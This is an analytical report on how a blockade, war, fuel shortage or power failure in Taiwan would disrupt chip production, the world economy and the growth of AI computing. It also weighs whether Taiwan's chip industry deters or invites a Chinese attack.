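Even a brief voltage drop can stop a machine partway through a step and spoil the wafers inside it. During a 90-minute grid failure in 2022, the voltage at some plants dropped for between 0.4 and 1 second, according to TechRadar's *Could a huge 90-minute power outage in Taiwan*.

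Droughts develop over months, so fabs have time to prepare. *Sovereignty in the digital era* (Baldoni and Di Luna, 2025) lists drought as one cause of the pandemic chip shortage. But TSMC brought in water by tanker in 2021 and reported no significant effect on its output. It has since built plants that recycle household wastewater for use in its fabs.

### A shortage of fuel

Taiwan imports about 96 percent of its energy. In 2025 natural gas produced 48 percent of its electricity, coal 35 percent and renewable sources 13 percent, according to *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*, by the American think tank CSIS. The gas arrives by ship as a liquid and is hard to store. Taiwan had enough in reserve for 11 days in May 2026, according to Energy Connects' *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026), though CSIS puts the figure at 12.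 The legal minimum will rise to 14 days in 2027. Taiwan also keeps enough coal for about 40 days and enough crude oil for 140, but it uses little oil to make electricity.

The war in Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping and cut off Taiwan's gas from Qatar. Ifri's *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) calculates that Qatar supplied 34 percent of Taiwan's gas imports in 2025, enough for about 16 percent of its electricity. No Qatari gas reached Taiwan in April or May.

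Taiwan bought gas elsewhere. The United States delivered 1.33 million tonnes between March and May, up from 0.44 million a year earlier, according to S&P Global. The increase was about half of what Qatar had delivered in the first three months of 2026. The Asian spot price, which buyers pay for single cargoes, more than doubled in early March.

Taiwan had no power shortages in the first months of the war. Supplies were still stable in late July, after the fighting had spread to the Red Sea (Chuang, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*, 2026). The war mainly raised costs. The state power company expected to spend over NT$120 billion ($3.8 billion) more on fuel in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026*, 2026). The government proposed a record supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion, with nearly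 70 percent for energy subsidies and investment (Eco-Business, *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*).

Fabs also need materials from the Gulf. Qatar processes about a third of Taiwan's helium, which fabs use for cooling. Oil and gas refining produces the sulphur used to make sulphuric acid. A Morgan Stanley analyst told Bloomberg in March that a disruption in the strait "wouldn't automatically halt chip production" but could raise its cost, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

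This experience is reassuring about the loss of one supplier, but it is little evidence of how Taiwan would cope with a blockade. Taiwan's ports were open throughout, so the reserve only had to last until the next ship arrived, whereas in a blockade no ships would come.

The government could then give the fabs priority. The consultancy Oxford Economics expected this to work for a while but thought a long shortage would inevitably disrupt chip production, according to Asia Business Daily's summary of its March report (*Prolonged Iran War Could Lead to Power Shortages*). TSMC uses 9 percent of Taiwan's electricity, according to CSIS. If gas ran out after 11 days, Taiwan would lose nearly half its generation, and TSMC would need about 17 percent of what was left (9 ÷ 52). If coal ran out after 40 days, renewable sources would provide about 13 percent of the usual supply. TSMC would need more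 than two-thirds of that, even at night and in calm weather.

By then, supplying the fabs would mean cutting off most homes and businesses, including TSMC's own suppliers. Rationing from the first day would make the fuel last longer. A research institute backed by Taiwan's government estimates that the island could go more than 40 days without imports if it used all its stocks. Two idle nuclear reactors could help later, but CSIS expects neither to restart before 2028.

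### Inspections, a blockade and war

China could disrupt trade without declaring a blockade. In a February 2026 report reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026), Bloomberg Economics describes how China might announce that its customs law applies around Taiwan and send coast guard ships to stop some vessels. Finished chips are small and valuable and usually leave by air, so the effect on chip buyers would depend largely on whether flights continued. But fuel and chemicals arrive by sea, and shipping companies and their insurers might stay away even if China let most ships through.

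A full blockade would stop Taiwan from exporting chips and importing fuel and materials. Bloomberg Economics expects stocks of chips elsewhere to run out within weeks. If the fabs had been idle, exports could take months to resume after the blockade ended. Suppose a blockade stopped the fabs for three months, restarting them took one month, processing new wafers took three, and packaging and testing took one. The first accelerators from those wafers would then leave Taiwan eight months after the blockade began. Half-finished wafers could shorten the gap if they were still usable.

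The fabs might not survive a war. Taiwan is densely built up, and many military targets are near important factories. Cyberattacks could cut power and water to the fabs, and engineers might not come to work during a siege. Foreign toolmakers would probably withdraw their staff. If the fabs were lost, other companies could replace only about a fifth of TSMC's AI output within three years.

Capturing the fabs intact would not restore the supply either. Vision of Humanity points out that China would have to run them under sanctions and after many of the engineers had left.

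### What the loss estimates count

Published estimates of the cost to the world economy range from about $2 trillion to more than $10 trillion. They cover different events, and some include much more than the loss of chips.

In the most detailed recent estimate, Bloomberg Economics puts the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion. The table shows its estimated loss of gross domestic product (GDP).

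| | War | Year-long blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

The war would also cost South Korea 23 percent of its GDP and Japan 14.7 percent, assuming heavy disruption to shipping as well as a shortage of chips.

Losing Taiwan's output would remove 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent for less advanced ones. Bloomberg Economics assumes that factories using chips would cut production in about the same proportion, so a blockade would reduce output of advanced electronics by 60 percent and output of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. In its war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, and the cuts outside China rise to 75 and 65 percent. The model then adds the losses of other industries that supply these factories, such as metalworking.

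In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops, American allies and China impose 50 percent tariffs on each other, and ports in East Asia lose capacity. The model also includes a financial panic similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Where an industry loses both its chips and its export markets, the model counts only the larger loss, because a factory that has already stopped for lack of chips cannot lose the same output again.

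The proportional cut in production is the weakest assumption. If one missing chip stops a whole car, a 30 percent shortage could cut production by far more than 30 percent. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost over 15 percent of world GDP if every industry that depends on chips stopped. But companies would use their inventories, redesign products and save scarce chips for the most profitable ones. The full year is also a simplification, since Bloomberg Economics itself expects a war to last a few months and a blockade to end much sooner than a year.

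The same report shows that the damage to an industry would depend heavily on whether it could get chips elsewhere. In a war, Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales, because TSMC makes all of the phones' main processors. Revenue from personal computers would fall by only 30 to 40 percent, because Intel makes most of their processors in its own fabs. Carmakers get about 18 percent of their chips from Taiwan. For BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen, this puts up to 1.9 million vehicles at risk in 2026, but only about 1 million in 2030, when more suitable fabs will be open in the United States and Europe.

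In a 2023 paper, staff at the US International Trade Commission, a government agency, made a narrower estimate that covered only chips. They found that Taiwan supplied about 44 percent of American imports of logic chips, and that a disruption there could raise the price of these chips for American manufacturers by up to 59 percent. The estimate leaves out the many more Taiwanese chips that enter the United States inside phones and computers assembled elsewhere.

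Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated in December 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Companies that use Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue, which made up most of the total. The estimate also included lost trade, but it left out sanctions, military action and knock-on effects. Lost revenue differs from lost GDP. If a phone maker loses $100 of sales but avoids buying perhaps $60 of parts, its own contribution to GDP falls by only $40, and the rest of the loss falls on its suppliers.

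| Estimate | Size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US International Trade Commission staff | Logic chip prices up to 59% higher | Chips only |
| Rhodium Group, blockade | Over $2 trillion at risk | Chips and disrupted trade |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, blockade | $2.7 trillion | Lost output in the whole economy, without a war |
| Bloomberg Economics, blockade | About $5.9 trillion | Chips, tariffs and finance |
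| Bloomberg Economics, war | $10.6 trillion | Chips, tariffs, finance, shipping and war damage in Taiwan |

The $5.9 trillion loss in Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario is 5.3 percent of the world GDP implied by the war estimate. On Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a blockade would cost less than half as much, $2.7 trillion. The two estimates are close for China and Taiwan, which together lose about $1.8 trillion in Bloomberg's scenario and $1.6 trillion in the institute's. The rest of the world loses about $4.1 trillion in Bloomberg's scenario and $1.1 trillion in the institute's. The estimates therefore differ mostly in how badly a chip shortage would hurt countries far from the blockade.

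Estimates of the cost of a war differ less. The institute puts it at $10 trillion, as did an earlier Bloomberg Economics estimate carried in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. A study reported by Bloomberg in June 2026 put the loss at over 8 percent of world GDP, including about $2 trillion for the European Union in the first year (CNA's *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* (2026)). Germany would suffer most within the EU, because its manufacturers need Taiwanese chips and Chinese rare earths. Leonard (2026), in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*, reports that European governments might have only hours to respond to a crisis and are not organised to act that fast.

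The estimates of what a war would cost rest on similar assumptions about trade and chips, so their similar totals are weak evidence that any of them is right. They are useful mainly for showing that such a war would cost more than the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic. The blockade estimates are more relevant to a company that needs to know what a chip shortage alone would do.

### How much AI computing growth would be lost

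None of these estimates separates out AI. Because existing accelerators would keep running, AI developers would mainly lose growth.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of chips grows at the same rate. The stock grew by a similar amount, 2.6 times, in the most recent year Epoch AI measured.

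Call today's stock 1. After m months of normal growth it would be

g = 2^(m/9)

If only a share s of the expected new chips arrives, the stock falls short of what buyers expected by

shortfall = (1 − s) × (1 − 1/g)

After 12 months without an interruption, the stock of chips would be expected to reach about 2.5 times its starting level. With no new chips, it would stay at its starting level, 60 percent less than expected. With 10 percent of the expected new supply, it would reach about 1.15 times its starting level, 54 percent less than expected.

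| Length of interruption | Expected stock | Shortfall with no new chips | Shortfall with 10% of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 21% | 19% |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 37% | 33% |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 60% | 54% |
| 24 months | 6.3 | 84% | 76% |

A small continuing supply of chips would do little to reduce the shortfall, because most of the expected stock has not been made yet. The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If the stock would only have doubled in a year, the shortfall with no new chips would be 50 percent. A lack of electricity for data centres would also reduce the shortfall, since there would have been no power for some of the missing chips.

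The calculation ignores inventories. At this rate of growth, one month of sales equals about 7 percent of the installed stock. If buyers had a month's worth of accelerators in warehouses or on ships, the 12-month shortfall would fall from 60 to 57 percent. The calculation also ignores the retirement of old chips. Some would fail without a replacement, but owners would keep others longer than planned, even though old accelerators use more electricity for the same work.

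Better software would soften the loss more than either of these. Epoch AI expects efficiency gains to let smaller, cheaper models match today's best ones quickly. If software doubled the work each chip could do in a year, a frozen stock of chips would still do twice as much as today. But the expected new chips would have used the same software, so output would remain 60 percent below what it could have been. Developers also need computing power to test new methods, so software would probably improve more slowly.

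The shortage would affect some users more than others. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, both faster than the world's stock of chips. A developer that had planned to quadruple its computing power in a year, and got none of the increase, would have 75 percent less than it planned. But Epoch AI finds that companies developing the most advanced models probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. They could try to rent more of the rest by outbidding other users, leaving users of cheaper services with smaller models or longer waits.

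A one-year interruption would reduce the stock of AI computing for years afterwards. If sales then resumed at the level they would have reached anyway, the stock would still be 24 percent below the expected level a year later. If sales instead restarted from their old level and grew at the old rate, the stock would stay a year behind. The second case is more plausible after a war, because TSMC would not have been building and equipping new fabs during the interruption.

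### Would the West's AI lose more than China's?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would harm Western AI much more than China's. They think that it could even give China a decisive advantage in AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four premises:

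1. The West has far more AI chips than China.
2. It gets nearly all its new ones from Taiwan.
3. An invasion would stop that supply.
4. China's own production would continue and grow, because China invests the equivalent of an American CHIPS Act in chipmaking every year.

The first three are sound, and the Arizona plants have weakened the second only slightly because they cannot yet package their wafers. Export controls also support the conclusion that the West would lose more. As Baldoni and Di Luna note, US rules bar TSMC from supplying advanced chips to Chinese companies, so an invasion could not cut off that supply. However, Chinese developers use some Nvidia chips, which they buy under licence, rent abroad or get from smugglers. TSMC makes those too, so new ones would stop arriving.

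Suppose the West has five times as much AI computing power as China, each expects to have 2.5 times its current amount in a year, and half of China's new chips come from TSMC. If TSMC's output stopped and the West got no other chips, after a year the West would have 60 percent less computing power than it expected, and China 30 percent less. The West would still lead, but by about 2.9 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

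China would therefore need several years to overtake the West. The table shows how many it would need if the West's stock did not grow and China's grew steadily from its own production.

| Growth in China's stock | West starts with 5 times as much | West starts with 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 4.0 years | 5.7 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |

The argument for a decisive Chinese advantage depends on the fourth premise, which is the weakest. Investment is a poor measure of output when the money cannot buy EUV machines. The export controls that make China less dependent on TSMC also make it harder for China to expand its own production. If Chinese production grew at the slower rate, Samsung, Intel and TSMC's American fabs would have time to replace much of the lost supply before China caught up.

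A war would also disrupt Chinese chipmaking. SMIC needs foreign chemicals and spare parts, and Huawei needs foreign high-bandwidth memory. Bloomberg Economics assumes that China's factories would be 30 percent short of chips even after China kept its own chips at home. Other trade would suffer too. A CSIS report found that 33 percent of China's imports passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to Prokerala's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Ships could sail around the east of Taiwan instead, but those waters might not be safe in a war.

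Hendrycks and colleagues' claim is about AI, so China's larger loss of GDP does not refute it. A government could protect its AI projects while the rest of the economy shrank. To do so, China and the United States would each have to find enough electricity, memory and materials for those projects during a war.

A long blockade without fighting would probably help China's AI the most relative to the West's. Western developers would get almost no new accelerators, while SMIC could keep buying many of its supplies abroad. But the blockade would have to last for years for China to overtake the West, and Bloomberg Economics doubts that a blockade could last even a year.

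## Whether chip production protects Taiwan from attack

A war over Taiwan would cut both China and the United States off from Taiwanese chips. The "silicon shield" is the claim that this prospect deters an attack on the island or secures outside help against one. Chip production probably gives both governments a reason for caution, but there is little evidence that it would decide whether China attacks. In AI, it may instead give China a reason to attack, because American developers now depend on TSMC far more than Chinese ones do.

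### Two versions of the argument

Craig Addison, a journalist who had edited an electronics magazine in Asia, argued in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000) that the United States would probably defend Taiwan to protect its own technology industry. This newspaper article is the usual source for the phrase "silicon shield". Taiwan was then the world's third-largest producer of computer hardware, and companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco relied on its factories. Addison compared Taiwan to Kuwait, and he thought the American-led force that drove out the Iraqi army in 1991 had acted mainly to protect the supply of oil.

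Over the next decade, Taiwanese companies moved much of their laptop and phone assembly to China. Addison (2022) explains in *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield* that he therefore made a different argument in his 2009 documentary. He argued that China would not attack Taiwan because it would harm itself, much as nuclear powers avoid attacking each other.

Taiwan's chip production might protect it in two ways. China might hold back from attacking to protect its own chip supply, and the United States might come to Taiwan's aid to protect its supply. Each reason would disappear if the country concerned made all the chips it needed, but the other could remain.

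Taiwanese leaders have used both versions, though often cautiously. President Tsai Ing-wen called the chip industry a "silicon shield" in the American magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The same year, her economy minister linked the industry to national security, but the ministry later said it was better to speak of Taiwan's important position in the global supply chain, according to the *Taipei Times*. In 2022 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said on American television that China would not attack because TSMC was there. Premier Su Tseng-chang replied that TSMC also needed a free and open country to develop in, the *Taipei Times* reported.

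The current government prefers to talk about partnership. In September 2026, President Lai Ching-te called Taiwan a trusted partner that keeps its promises to supply the world (Taipei Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026)). In November, his foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States could not win the AI race without Taiwan. His argument is close to Addison's original one, with AI in place of personal computers. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that the State Department responded by praising trade ties and welcoming TSMC's investment in Arizona.

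### Would China hold back to keep its chips?

The Chinese version needs three premises:

1. China's economy needs chips from Taiwan.
2. An attack would stop the supply, and China could not restart it.
3. The loss would be large enough to change Beijing's decision.

In 2020, more than 90 percent of the chips used in China came from abroad or from foreign companies' plants there. Asia Times estimates that Taiwan supplies about a third of China's chips. Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) says TSMC alone supplied 70 percent of the chips that Chinese companies could not make themselves. The 70 percent figure is impossible by value, because China imported more than $400 billion of chips in 2021 and TSMC's total revenue was $57 billion.

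Trade with China has since become less important to Taiwan. China took 42 percent of Taiwan's exports in 2010 and 35 percent in 2023, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. By late 2025 Taiwan was exporting more goods to the United States than to China for the first time in over two decades, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025).

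China's dependence has fallen most in AI. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* notes that until recently TSMC made nearly all of China's AI computing hardware, but export controls have since reduced that supply. The controls have therefore weakened this version of the shield, but if China attacked, it would still lose Taiwanese chips for phones, computers and cars, including many that its factories put into products for export.

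The second premise is the strongest. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its fabs need constant contact with suppliers and customers abroad (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*). Pham and Scholten (2026) go further in *The Chain of Peace*, arguing that the foreign companies behind TSMC, such as ASML, deter China more than TSMC itself does. If TSMC could make chips with only Taiwanese machines and materials, China would have a reason to invade and take them.

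This is a good argument against invading to capture the fabs. It is weaker if China wants Taiwan for other reasons, because China might then accept losing them. Western governments have also already carried out part of the threat by blocking China from buying EUV machines, so the prospect of losing access to those machines gives China no further reason to avoid a war. These governments could still withhold other supplies, such as spare parts for older machines and Japanese chemicals.

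The third premise depends on how much Beijing values control of Taiwan. Let V be that value, p the chance that an attack succeeds, and R the cost to Beijing of continuing to wait. Let C be the cost of a war apart from chips, and c the additional cost of losing Taiwan's chips. A government that weighed everything in this way would attack if

p × V + R > C + c

Suppose C is 100 and c is 10. The chips then change China's decision only if the left side is between 100 and 110. Below 100, China would hold back even if Taiwan made no chips, and above 110 it would attack despite losing them. Chips could prevent a war within that range, but Taiwan cannot know whether Beijing's calculation falls there.

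Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, a podcast from the US Army War College, gives reasons to think that c is small compared with C. China sold more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone, and would probably lose most of that trade in a war with them. Cliff also doubts that anyone can calculate V. China already trades with Taiwan almost freely, so political control would bring it few material benefits. The value of control would be mostly symbolic, but a leader who seemed to be losing Taiwan for good could lose power. Cliff thinks China's leaders would accept almost any consequences to avoid losing Taiwan permanently.

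Beijing has nevertheless been willing to wait. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), the article the podcast discusses, recalls that Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that Taiwan might return in a hundred years. Mao said he wouldn't want it if the Americans handed it over at once, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Waiting may have become a worse option for Beijing since then, as fewer people in Taiwan favour unification.

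The absence of a Chinese invasion is weak evidence that chip production protects Taiwan, because China did not invade between 1949 and 1987 either, before TSMC existed. American naval power and China's lack of landing ships are enough to explain why it did not invade in those years, and they may explain many of the later years too.

### Would the United States fight for Taiwan's chips?

The American version needs four premises:

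1. The United States would suffer badly without Taiwan's chips.
2. American forces could protect the supply.
3. A president would risk war with a nuclear-armed China to do so.
4. Chinese leaders would expect this before they attacked.

The first premise is stronger now than when Addison wrote because American AI developers need accelerators. In December 2021, a Pentagon official told the Senate that chips were a key reason Taiwan's security mattered to the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends using this dependence to persuade American businesses and Beijing that stability matters.

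Protecting the chip supply would be much harder. TSMC's fabs are on the western coastal plain, many of them near beaches where an invasion force might land. In July 2020, Taiwanese troops rehearsed retaking an air base nine minutes' drive from a major TSMC fab in Taichung. Even if American forces won a battle there, the fabs might no longer work.

Addison's comparison with Kuwait is weak. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells there in 1991, but crews put out the last fire within the year, and most of the oil was still in the ground. A wrecked fab would take years to replace. Iraq, unlike China, also had no nuclear weapons.

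The comparison works better for a blockade, because the fabs would still be intact and ships that broke through with fuel and materials could help restart them. Chips therefore give the United States a strong reason to prevent a war or end a blockade, but a much weaker reason to keep fighting after an invasion has begun.

American presidents have deliberately left unclear whether they would fight for Taiwan. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's plants cannot justify a war with China. The opinion article *There is no such thing as a “silicon shield”* (Taipei Times, 2025) predicts that the United States would help Taiwan because of its location rather than its chips. It points out that the United States supported Taiwan when Taiwan was a poor dictatorship with no TSMC. If that is right, the chips add little to Taiwan's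 protection.

Chinese leaders might also expect to win before American forces could arrive. A Chinese analyst with contacts in the navy told McKinney and Harris that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, and Cliff doubts that China can conquer the island at all. But if Chinese leaders believed those numbers, they would worry less about whether the United States was willing to fight.

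### Economic ties and war in other cases

| Case | Economic tie | Outcome | Main difference from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1914 | Heavy trade between rivals | War | Other suppliers could replace most goods |
| Japan, 1941 | Japan depended on imported oil | Japan seized oil fields in Southeast Asia | Captured oil fields could produce again |
| Germany and Sweden, Second World War | Germany bought Swedish iron ore | No invasion | Germany could get what it most wanted through trade |
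| France and West Germany after 1945 | A shared market in coal and steel | Peace | Neither claimed the other as its own territory |
| Russia and Ukraine, 2022 | Russia sold energy to Europe | Russia invaded | Russia could send much of its energy elsewhere |

Wallace Gregson, a retired American general and former Pentagon official, cites the First World War to show that trade alone does not prevent war. The example is fair but limited, because no European country in 1914 depended on a single foreign manufacturer as Nvidia depends on TSMC. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is closer in motive, because the Russian government, like China's, regarded its neighbour as part of its own nation. Russia also accepted large economic losses to attack.

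Japan is the most instructive precedent for AI chips. Pham and Scholten discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. In 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which then went to war partly to capture another supply. Export controls have similarly given China less to lose by fighting. But China probably couldn't run captured fabs, so the controls don't give it the reason for conquest that Japan had.

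### The broken nest proposal

McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to disable its own chip industry if China invaded. They wanted to make the loss of the chips certain, so that China would lose more than it gained by taking the island. The title of their paper comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that it would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the harm it would suffer would outweigh the gains even if it succeeded. McKinney and Harris thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, which would make denial less credible. They preferred a form of punishment that did not rely on an American threat of war. In addition to the loss of TSMC, they proposed economic sanctions, refuge abroad for Taiwanese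 chip engineers, and preparations for long resistance on the island. They also wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that it would not support formal independence for Taiwan.

Supporters of disabling Taiwan's chip plants if China invades cite the precedent of Sweden, which planned to disable its iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany never did, but it could buy the ore for most of the war, so it had little reason to attack. Taiwan's case is different because China wants sovereignty over the island, which it cannot buy.

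The main difficulty with threatening to destroy the chip industry is that China may not believe Taiwan would do it. Carrying out the threat after a defeat would destroy the livelihoods of many Taiwanese and could no longer prevent the invasion, so Chinese leaders could decide that Taiwan was bluffing. McKinney and Harris recognise the problem and suggest that Taiwan commit itself in advance, but this would risk destroying the industry because of a false alarm.

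Eric Chan of the US Air Force objected that the loss of chips would be minor compared with the other losses from a war. Cliff agrees, but thinks the proposal has some value because anything that makes an attack less attractive helps. He would still rely mainly on the ability to defeat an invasion. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's armed forces need chips for their missiles. This objection is weaker, since a new wafer takes months to process and Taiwan would have to fight mostly with weapons it already had.

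Export controls have since created another problem for the threat to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades. In 2021 McKinney and Harris could describe TSMC as China's most important chip supplier, but the controls now limit what it can sell there. If Beijing's main concern were now the AI race, it might want the plants destroyed, because American developers would lose more than Chinese ones.

Taiwan's government has rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's plants in a war. In October 2022 Bloomberg reported that American officials had considered evacuating the company's engineers if war broke out, and that some favoured threatening to destroy the plants. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told the legislature there was "no such plot" (Chung, *South China Morning Post*). Chen Ming-tong, the head of the National Security Bureau, also denied any such plan (Taiwan News). He thought destruction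 was unnecessary because the fabs could not keep working without foreign equipment and materials (Tom's Hardware).

The idea returned in May 2023, when the American congressman Seth Moulton suggested telling China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official at the same event, immediately objected because of the damage it would do to the world economy. Chiu said that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, according to Taiwan News. An American threat to destroy Taiwan's largest company could also make Taiwanese people less willing to fight alongside the United States.

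In *Deterrence Gap* (2024), McKinney and Harris place less weight on any single threat than they had before. They argue that Taiwan needs several deterrents that support each other, because each loses force over time.

### Chips as a reason to attack

A valuable industry can also attract an attacker. In Addison's documentary, Chih-Yuan Lu, president of the Taiwanese memory-chip company Macronix, compared having one to carrying jade in your pocket when you can't defend yourself. This argument assumes that China could use the fabs if it seized them, which it probably couldn't.

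A newer argument assumes only that China wants to stop the United States from using Taiwan's chips. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) starts from the belief, common in Washington, that the country with the best AI could gain a decisive military and economic advantage. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to pull far ahead, they would have a reason to cut off its supply of Taiwanese chips, and to do so before TSMC's American plants could replace Taiwan's, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not expect before 2030.

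In his January 2026 essay, Thompson similarly argued that China could destroy TSMC's fabs with missiles, without landing soldiers. He thinks this would become China's best strategy if the United States alone had militarily decisive AI. He therefore wants China to depend on TSMC too. He proposes selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Huawei use TSMC, but banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs.

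Thompson's remedy of selling chips to China would give it more to lose, but China would feel the loss only slowly, because a supply cut would not affect the chips it had already bought. The sales would also narrow the American lead that the export controls protect. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead in AI is more dangerous than a war over Taiwan would reject the remedy.

Timing also weakens the argument for an attack. On the earlier estimate of lost computing growth, stopping all new chips a year before an American breakthrough would leave the world's stock 60 percent below the expected level, but stopping them three months before would leave it 21 percent below. China would therefore do the most damage by attacking early, when it had the least evidence that a breakthrough was coming. By the time the danger was clear, American data centres would already have most of the chips they needed.

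China's public behaviour does not suggest it sees AI in this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also note that China has concentrated on practical uses such as robotics. They expect politics to remain China's main consideration over Taiwan, and mention its weak economy and corruption in its armed forces as reasons for caution. China's private beliefs could differ, and a government planning a surprise attack would have good reason to hide them.

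AI is therefore more likely to affect when Beijing starts a war it already wants for other reasons than to cause one on its own. Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, and the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year. If Beijing were deciding between 2027 and 2032, American dependence on Taiwanese chips would be a reason to choose 2027.

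### Does building in Arizona weaken the shield?

Taiwan's main opposition party, the Kuomintang, thinks chip production protects the island from attack. When TSMC raised its planned US investment to $165 billion in March 2025, the party accused President Lai of letting a foreign government weaken this protection (Li, 2025, *TSMC chip plans in US fuel China security fears in Taiwan*). Its leader in the legislature, Fu Kun-chi, confronted the premier, Cho Jung-tai, over the plan. Cho answered that the government could not tell private companies how to operate but would review major investments (Taiwan News).

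At least one American politician has reasoned the way the Kuomintang fears. Vivek Ramaswamy, who sought the Republican presidential nomination in 2023, said he would defend Taiwan only until the United States could make its own advanced chips, according to Jesse R. in the magazine *New Bloom*. RSIS's *Taiwan’s Tech Titans* (2025) asks whether other American leaders might reach the same conclusion and advises TSMC to keep its best technology in Taiwan.

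Others reply that Taiwan will remain hard to replace. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, argued that a country without research into the next generation of transistors cannot lead the industry, and TSMC does most of that research in Taiwan. TrendForce forecast in March 2025 that Taiwan's share of advanced production would fall from 71 percent in 2025 to 58 percent in 2030, while the American share would double to 22 percent, according to Taiwan News. The capacity estimate given earlier implies that the world would still lose about 70 percent of its leading-edge production if Taiwan's fabs stopped in 2030.

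The US military could become less dependent on Taiwan's chips sooner than that figure suggests. In an emergency, the US government could reserve chips from TSMC's Arizona plants, Intel and Samsung for weapons and the most important AI projects, while phone makers and ordinary cloud customers went without. The government might then feel able to stay out of a war over Taiwan, even though American companies would suffer severely.

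A third group thinks the plants bind the two countries together. Goldstein agrees, but he worries that TSMC's investment will look like a large bribe and draw the United States into a war. An Arizona site that needs masks, research and experienced engineers from Taiwan gives Americans more reason to protect the island than a site that could run alone, although the workers and suppliers of an independent site might still favour close relations.

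Moving production also reduces what China could gain by attacking. If American AI developers could get most of their chips elsewhere, destroying the fabs in Taiwan would no longer slow them much. In Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, the years before then are the dangerous ones, which suggests that Taiwan's armed forces need to become stronger while the new plants are still being built. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. But he warned against spending too little on asymmetric defence, the relatively cheap weapons that could inflict heavy losses on an invader (Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

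In a March 2025 survey that Taiwan News cites from Nikkei Asia, 43.8 percent of people in Taiwan supported TSMC's American investment and 42.8 percent opposed it, a gap too small to show which side was larger. TSMC has since added $100 billion to the plan, so views may have changed. More than half of respondents doubted that the United States would defend Taiwan if China attacked. Taiwan still made nearly all of the world's leading AI chips at the time, so many respondents evidently did not expect the chips to guarantee American help.

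## Who can use the concentration as leverage

Leverage over a supply chain is the ability to deny others something they need or to set conditions for supplying it. A large market share doesn't guarantee that leverage. Until 2020 TSMC made the processors for Huawei's phones, and Huawei was its second-largest customer. The United States made almost no leading-edge chips for outside customers, yet it was able to force TSMC to stop supplying Huawei because TSMC could not replace the American machines and software in its fabs.

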